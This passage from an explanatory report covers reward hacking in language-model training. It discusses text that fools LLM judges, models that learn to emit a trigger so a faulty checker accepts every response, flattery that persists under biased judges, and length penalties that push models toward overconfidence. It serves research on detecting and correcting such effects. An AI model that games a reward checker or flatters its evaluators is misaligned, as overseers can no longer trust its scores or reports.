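Developers can also retrain the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned a judge on short pieces of text that had fooled it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge across two datasets. But a new search found text that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

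### Alternating with a correct checker

If accurate scores are available but expensive, a developer can use them for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this in arithmetic experiments by alternating between a checker with a planted error and a correct one. When the faulty checker alone caused a plateau, using the correct checker once every 10 steps reduced the plateau to a delay. When the faulty checker alone caused a collapse, using the correct one every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the correct checker every second step.

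In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker accepted every response and provided no further training signal. Nearly all the useful learning then came from the steps with the correct checker.

The b/β rule gives a similar prediction for flattery. If an accurate judge scores a share a of the training steps, the average bias falls to (1 − a)b. At β = 0.1, flattery ends at 69% with no accurately scored steps, 62% with one in 10, and 33% with one in two. An accurate judge does not penalize flattery that leaves quality unchanged, so it lowers the average bias but does not train the policy against flattery. Alternating judges therefore protects response quality better than it removes a habit such as flattery.

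The cost depends on the source of the accurate scores. In a run of 480 steps with 128 responses each, using accurate scores at one step in 10 requires 6,144 of them, and using them at every other step requires 30,720. That may be affordable with a larger judge model, but rarely with human experts.

### When the pressure moves to another trait

Removing one bias can make another trait more common, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a reward model's scores and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens to discourage long responses. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps each.

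| | No deduction | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the deduction, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the deduction caused the harm. The experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the model became overconfident or because shorter responses left less room for reasoning.

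At the tilted optimum, removing a bias towards one trait has no effect on a second trait that is independent of the first in both frequency and score. Substitution occurs when traits are correlated. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty also penalizes doubt. At 4 points per 100 tokens, a 12-token caveat lowers the score by 0.48 points. Under the rule, with the β of 0.02 used in these runs, this reduces the log-odds of including the caveat by 24. GRPO's rescaling and the limited number of steps made the actual change much smaller, but it was in the same direction.

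The usual checks can't detect this because they apply the corrected reward to a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward, correction and test responses can lead to success, substitution or overcorrection, depending on the reference policy. Even with perfect quality labels for the test responses, one couldn't tell which will happen. In their tests of a published length correction, the overall correlation between length and reward nearly vanished on one benchmark, but among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favored shorter ones.

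The developer therefore has to look at what the policy produces under the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two different reference policies, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Such a check covers only the traits the developer chooses to track, so it can miss unexpected ones, such as mentions of goblins.
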